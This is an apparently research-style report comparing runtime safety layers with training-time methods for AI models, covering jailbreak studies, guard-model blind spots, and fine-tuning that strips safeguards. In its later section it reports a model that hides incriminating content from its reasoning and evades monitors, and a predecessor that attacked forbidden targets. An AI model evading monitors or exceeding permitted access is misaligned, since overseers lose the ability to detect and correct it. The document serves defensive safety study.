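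### Pharmacy directions that a program can check

Rules work much better for the directions on a medicine label. At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians retype each doctor's directions in standard language, and a pharmacist checks the result before the medicine goes out. A single wrong word can kill the patient, for example if a technician types "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate capsules.

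Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests the standard wording to the technician. It works in three stages. Fixed rules first tidy up the doctor's text. A small language model then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information. Finally, a program assembles these parts into a sentence, unless one of five rules stops it:

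- A part conflicts with the pharmacy's catalogue of medicines.
- A part has more than one value, such as two different doses.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

If a rule fires, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician writes the direction unaided. Once the language model has extracted the parts correctly, a program can apply all five rules exactly, just as it can apply a dose limit.

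The last four rules only test whether the direction is complete and unambiguous. If the language model misread "weekly" as "daily", the direction would still have exactly one frequency and would pass all four. The catalogue would catch the error only if it listed the right frequency for that drug.

A second check in MEDIC compares the doctor's direction with the technician's version part by part. It flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction. The test contained only known errors, so it did not measure how often the check flags correct directions. Pais and colleagues add that the check performed differently in live use, where human behaviour and poor data affected its performance.

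### How much the pharmacy's rules helped

The researchers measured *near-misses*, which are errors caught before they reach the patient. They had experts review suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and count the errors that could have become near-misses. They published only ratios, for confidentiality. For every 100 such errors MEDIC made, a larger language model trained on 1.5 million directions made 151 (95% confidence interval 103 to 231), and the best version of Anthropic's Claude they tried made 438.

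MEDIC's lead over the larger model came entirely from knowing when to stop. Its rules let it make a suggestion in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the larger model made only 58 errors to MEDIC's 100. The larger model's other $151 - 58 = 93$ errors, or 62% of its total, fell in the fifth of cases where MEDIC stayed silent. Its error rate there was

$$\frac{93/20}{58/80} \approx 6.4$$

times its rate in the rest. The 80% figure is a rounded one, and the true multiple could be anywhere from about 4 to 14, even before allowing for chance.

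These figures also suggest that if MEDIC ran alongside the larger model as a constraint layer, withholding the model's suggestion whenever one of the five rules fired, errors would fall from 151 to 58, fewer than either system makes alone. Technicians would then have to write about a fifth of the directions themselves. The comparison counts no errors for those directions, although technicians also make mistakes.

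The live test at Amazon Pharmacy included the technicians. After MEDIC replaced an older system that combined rules with machine learning, near-misses in directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted its suggestions 28.5% more often and made 44.3% fewer edits to the ones they accepted. Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after comparison, since other changes at the same time may have contributed. The test also can't separate the effect of the five rules from that of the new language model, because Amazon Pharmacy introduced them together.

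A further problem with counting near-misses is that their number depends both on how many errors occur and on how many the pharmacists catch. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and pharmacists catch 95% of them, so 50 reach patients. If a new system cuts the errors to 750 but its polished wording makes the pharmacists less careful, so that they catch only 85%, near-misses fall 33%, from 950 to about 638, while errors reaching patients rise from 50 to about 112. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the study had no direct patient feedback that could rule it out.

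The study appeared in April 2024, and its comparison with general-purpose models is now mostly out of date. The newest models tested were the versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro available in December 2023. The results also cover only directions in which each part has a single value. More than 98% of directions meet this condition, but the rest, such as "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime", are more prone to error.

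A newer model might need the rules less often, but they still apply. An instruction to take a tablet is incomplete without a dose, and a program can detect the omission whichever model wrote the instruction. There is no such list of required parts for a safe reply to someone in despair.

### What an outside audit can measure

Researchers without access to a company's systems can test self-harm advice by putting the same questions to several chatbots and having clinicians rate the answers. They need to ask each question many times because a chatbot's answers can vary. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

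Even a very thorough audit of this kind measures only the whole system. Consider two hypothetical chatbots:

| | Model writes a harmful answer | Layer lets it through | User gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, no layer | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Chatbot B, with a layer | 40% | 5% | 2% |

If the layer fails, or if another company rents the same model without it, chatbot B gives harmful answers 40% of the time. An auditor who sees only the last column would miss this and rate the two chatbots as equally safe. Chatbot A has no layer that could fail, but an operator could add one to make it safer.

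The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably identify its source either. *First Amended Complaint* cites ChatGPT's refusal to supply the full text of a copyrighted book as evidence that OpenAI can automatically block users and stop a conversation. It also cites OpenAI's explanation that the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. The book refusal could have come from that training, a separate filter or both, and the user would see much the same sentence. The same uncertainty applies to the 100 or more times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help.

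The operator can show whether the model or the layer stopped a response by recording which component blocked it, or by letting auditors test the model with the layer switched off. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was close to the second kind of test for conversations about suicide. The results differed little, but the layer had been built for other subjects.

The test format also affects the result. The complaint cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, got a perfect score for self-harm instructions on single-question tests but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may have contained different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop, although OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. An audit that asks each question in a new chat could therefore give a good rating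 to a system that fails in conversations lasting hours.

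## Comparisons with training-time methods

The two hypothetical chatbots above give users harmful answers equally often, but chatbot A's model rarely writes one in the first place. Developers produce such a model with training-time methods. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, while safe-completion training teaches it to answer as fully as is safe. Data removal keeps dangerous material out of its training data.

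### Teaching a model to refuse, or to answer in part

Refusal training begins after the model has learned language from a large body of text. The developer first trains it on example requests with suitable responses, some of which are refusals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and gets a higher reward for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The trained model still has dangerous knowledge but is less likely to use it.

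Refusal training can lead a model to give opposite responses to two requests for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two questions seeking the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the question that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, although the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

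Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the safety of each response, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

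$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to a safe alternative might score $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer. Because $s$ is also lower for severe violations than for slight ones, training discourages the worst answers most.

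To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe.

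The safe answers also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Part of that gain arises because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They preferred the safe-completion version for helpfulness in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's, and gave the safe-completion version a third fewer of the lowest safety ratings.

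GPT-5 improved on o3 by more than this. Its share of safe answers was about 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 is a more capable model with different training data, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to safe-completion training. The human reviewers still rated about 10% of GPT-5's answers unsafe, so a constraint layer would still have many unsafe answers to catch.

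### Removing dangerous material from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the data before training. Its filter works like the cascades that Anthropic uses on live traffic. The filter checks every document against a list of keywords and sends any that contain two or more of them to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

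The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Missing some harmless documents hurts a model much less than blocking 8% of traffic would hurt a chat service, which would lose its users. A training filter can therefore tolerate many more false positives than a constraint layer can.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original, then tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. When the models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on the filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

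One weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant research abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore find and use what its training left out, although the researchers point out that a person with the same tool could too.

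The results also come from small models and multiple-choice tests. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology test, where always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions that models could guess from the options alone. A frontier model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and tests on small models can't rule that out.

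Data removal is best suited to specialised technical knowledge. A model can produce text that encourages someone to harm themselves without such knowledge, and a health assistant needs information about what a paracetamol overdose is to warn against one.

### Tests of both approaches on one task

An early comparison covered a single forbidden behaviour, helping a user to build a bomb. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested 16 defences:

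- seven commercial models with ordinary safety training
- three versions of GPT-3.5 with further training on 3,725 known attacks
- five existing classifiers
- one classifier that the researchers built themselves

People judged the answers, and they counted an answer as harmful only if it gave enough detail to build a lethal device.

Every defence failed against at least one attack. The researchers wrote one request by hand and adjusted it for each model, and it worked on all seven commercial models in 20% to 100% of tries. The extra training on known attacks fully protected GPT-3.5 against 321 published jailbreaks and an automated attack, but the handwritten request still worked in 10% to 60% of tries.

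The classifiers had different weaknesses. One was GPT-4o, instructed to judge whether an answer was harmful. As a chatbot, GPT-4o complied with the handwritten request every time, but as a classifier it identified all the explicit answers the request produced. It failed completely against an attack aimed at the classifier. The researchers' own classifier withstood that attack but missed one of the 321 published jailbreaks.

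We can't use these results to rank the two approaches because the study applied different standards to them. It counted a trained model as broken if a single attack succeeded, and a classifier as broken if catching every successful jailbreak would have required refusing more than 5% of ordinary requests. The models are also several generations old. The GPT-4o result is still interesting because the same network could identify a harmful answer that its training had not stopped it from writing.

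Two more recent studies compare the approaches directly. In one, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same automated attack against two older 7-billion-parameter models. It succeeded on about 74% of harmful requests with Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and about 15% with Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. Adding a guard model to Vicuna reduced the rate to 3%, so in this test a guard around a model with weak safety training worked better than good safety training alone. But 19% of requests still succeeded against the guard under a different attack that rewrote its own prompts, so the guard's advantage depended on the attack.

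Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how wording affects training and guard models. The study took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, all with the same intent. The guarded model was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and it counted as refusing only if it did not comply in any of eight tries. Karne set each guard model to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The study also tested an attention probe, a probe that learns which parts of the prompt to weight most heavily. These are the shares of harmful requests that each safeguard would have stopped on its own:

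| Safeguard | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4's own training | 47% | 89% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Attention probe on Gemma 4 | 45% | 94% | 99% |

Neither approach is consistently better. Gemma's training stopped more blunt requests than gpt-oss-safeguard did, but fewer indirect ones. The comparison is only approximate, because the table doesn't include how often Gemma refuses harmless requests. It also puts the layers at a disadvantage, because the guard models and the probe received only the prompt, not Gemma's answer.

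### Where constraint layers do worse

**Public or stolen weights.** A constraint layer works only while the operator controls how people use the model. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the layer. The effects of refusal training stay in the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

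Protection from data removal lasted much longer in their tests. They trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which a small group could easily afford, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist a well-funded attacker. Still, for a developer who publishes weights, data removal is the only method discussed here with good evidence of lasting protection.

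**Partial answers.** Most constraint layers can only pass or stop the text the model has written. If the best answer to a question about car theft is a general account of common methods without instructions, such a layer can block the instructions but can't write the general account. OpenAI changed its policy to allow such answers, and safe-completion training teaches the model to write them. The reviewers preferred the safe-completion model, which suggests that users benefit.

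An operator can get closer to this without retraining. The fallback in Claude Fable 5 gives the user a complete answer from a weaker model, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes adjusting a model while it writes so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. An operator that rents its model could not use the *ALTSTEER* method, just as it could not use a probe.

If the text leaves out a decisive fact, such as the time of the last dose or who owns the system an exploit targets, that fact is unavailable to both a constraint layer and a trained model. The trained model can still reply with a question about it or a conditional answer, such as "only if you have taken none today". A layer that checks the finished answer has to pass or block it on the evidence available.

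Training has only a small advantage in taking account of who the user is, because users can lie to either kind of safeguard and operators can supply either with outside facts. OpenAI makes both its model and its monitoring more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. Removing information from the training data withholds it from users whoever they are, so legitimate researchers lose it too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the removed material, since a model trained without it can still use what it reads there.

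The theorems on external filters depend on a guarded model that can decode a disguised request the filter can't. Refusal training removes this gap because the same network decodes the request and decides whether to answer. This only helps if the model also recognises the decoded request as harmful.

Karne's results suggest that this often doesn't happen. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, and its activations indicated harm much less strongly for these than for the ones it refused. Milder requests don't explain the weaker signal. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and two automated graders agreed that 297 of these answers were harmful. A separate classifier that is better at recognising harm can catch some of what the model misses, as gpt-oss-safeguard did.

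### Where training does worse

**Urgent repairs.** When somebody publishes a new jailbreak, an operator can add a rule or retrain a small classifier without touching the guarded model. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's layer this way in under three weeks. Data removal is the hardest method to update, because the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch. Even the small model trained by O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens of text.

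Developers can add new refusals more quickly, but a patch may cover only the attacks it includes. After its extra training, GPT-3.5 resisted the published jailbreaks but still complied with the handwritten request. Wang and colleagues also found that the model refused more harmless requests when attack examples made up a larger share of its training data. Because the same weights produce all of the model's outputs, the developer has to check that a safety patch hasn't damaged anything else the model does. A new constraint layer can also wrongly block outputs, but the operator can switch it off without changing the model.

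**Later fine-tuning.** Many companies train a general model further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this could undo *circuit breaking*, a training-time method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. The protection quickly disappeared when they continued training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models trained on filtered data did not regain the missing knowledge from the same articles.

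A company that fine-tunes a model can accidentally remove a safeguard built in during training. A separate guard model is unaffected because its weights don't change, although it may have to handle more harmful answers than before. A probe is less secure because it depends on the model's activations, which fine-tuning can alter.

**Long conversations.** OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This matters most for people in distress, who may talk to a chatbot for hours. A guard model can assess each exchange separately, so that earlier messages don't affect the result. But it will then miss any danger that is apparent only in light of those messages.

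There is little evidence on which approach copes better. *SafeDream* (2026) compares guard models with training-time methods in multi-turn conversations, and counts a trained model's refusal as a detection. TARS, a training-time method, had the lowest false-positive rate, but that alone doesn't make it the best, because a model that rarely refuses will also have few false positives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, including in longer interactions, but gives no figures.

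### Using both: GPT-6 Astra

The weaknesses of the two approaches are different enough that large developers use both. OpenAI describes Astra, released in September 2026, as the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its protection against misuse has several parts:

- The model has training to refuse harmful cyber requests.
- Classifiers check activity while the system is running. OpenAI added *activation classifiers*, which are probes in this report's terms, for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and built on them for Astra.
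- Offline detection looks for abuse after the event, so that the company can act against the people responsible.
- A rapid-response team investigates new jailbreaks around the clock.

OpenAI also made the safeguards better at assessing several conversations together. This could help against users who split a harmful task across conversations on one account.

OpenAI tested the models' trained refusals on its own set of cyber jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier figure. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it chose the attacks, or give a comparable figure for the classifiers or the whole stack. We therefore can't work out from the announcement how many attacks would get past everything.

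A second set of classifiers protects against harmful actions that no user requested. They check the model's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI tested how often these classifiers would be needed by giving the models very hard hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby, with the safeguards prevented from intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Changes to the model had apparently removed most of the need for these classifiers, at least in this test.

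Changes to a model can also make a layer less effective. The *Safety overview* reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. A classifier that worked well on one model's reasoning may therefore miss more misbehavior in the next model's, even if the new model misbehaves less often. The developer has to test the layer and model together again with each new model.

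There is some evidence that safety training still helps when an operator adds other defences. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 with and without safety training. Attacks succeeded less often against the trained version with every defence tested. However, those defences changed the prompt or the model's choice of words, and none used a separate classifier.

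### How often both fail together

Suppose the model's training fails on 10% of harmful requests and the layer fails on 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail on $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, or 0.5% of harmful requests. If the layer fails only on requests that training also misses, both fail on 5%, and training adds no protection beyond the layer's. If the layer catches everything that training misses, no harmful answers get through. The same two failure rates could therefore produce anywhere from zero to 50,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests.

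Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two safeguards that receive the same inputs. If they fail at rates $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

Here $\sigma_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$ is the standard deviation of the first safeguard's results, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and $\sigma_b$ is the same for the second. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, so the joint failure rate is about $0.005 + 0.065\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint failure rate from 0.5% to 1.8%.

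Multiplying the two rates is correct, whatever the correlation, if the layer's 5% miss rate is measured only on requests that the model would answer. Anthropic's reduction from 86% to 4.4% implies a miss rate of this kind. Most benchmarks test a guard model on every harmful prompt in a collection, including many that the guarded model would refuse anyway. Karne argues that catching those prompts adds nothing, and measures how often guard models catch the prompts that the guarded model would answer.

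The results make it possible to calculate the overlap. With direct wording, Gemma answered 71 of the 647 requests, or 11%. The last two columns compare the actual rate of joint failure with the rate we would expect if the failures were independent:

| Safeguard | Missed by the safeguard | Missed and answered by Gemma | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
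| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| Attention probe on Gemma 4 | 6% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

Cases where a guard model missed a harmful request and Gemma answered it were two to three times as common as they would be if the two failures were independent. For the probe, they were about five times as common. The probe's failures probably overlap more with Gemma's because it reads Gemma's own activations. The probe missed about half as many harmful requests as Qwen3Guard overall, but about as many of the ones Gemma would answer.

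Karne also looked for the cause by changing the guard model's activations. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne calculated the average difference between its activations for indirect and blunt wording, then added this difference as it processed the indirect requests. Qwen3Guard then flagged all of them, although the text was unchanged. A shift calculated from harmless requests raised the figure to 96%. The guard model apparently treated bluntness itself as a sign of harm, as Gemma seemed to.

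These figures probably overstate the overlap for a layer that reads the answer. A softly worded request may still produce plainly harmful instructions, which an output check would examine. Llama Guard flagged far more of the answers than of the prompts for one attack that Xin and colleagues tested. There seems to be no public measurement of the overlap between trained refusals and an output classifier in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI's announcements for Astra don't include one.

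Anthropic's replay of red-team prompts comes closest to a direct comparison. Adding both classifiers cut the rate of harmful answers from 14% to 0.5%, so they let through about one in 28 of the harmful answers that training had failed to prevent. But that prototype refused far too many ordinary requests, so a usable layer would probably have missed more.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the overlap between layers rather than between a layer and training. They note that two safeguards can both be vulnerable on the same forbidden subject without the same prompt getting past both, so they also attacked the assembled system. Six safeguards around Vicuna, without the guard model, let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests of the six. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that this line of research included only one language model as a judge and no handwritten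 rules. A dose check might overlap less with a model's training, because it fails when somebody enters the wrong weight, not when a request sounds innocent.

Combining safeguards also increases wrongful refusals. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts on its own, 26 with the guard model and 83 with all seven safeguards. With Llama 2, the seven safeguards let no attacks through, but they also refused every harmless prompt.

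A developer can reduce the overlap by training the layer on the requests that the model misses. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings. Its detection rate on unseen indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data had been harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced this to 1.1% and lowered the detection rate only to 89%.

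The retrained guard model remained too sensitive to alarming words. It flagged 9% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% before. Adding harmless requests with such words, and penalising changes to the scores of harmless text, reduced this to 4.8%, but also lowered the detection rate for persuasively phrased harmful requests from 36% to 23%.
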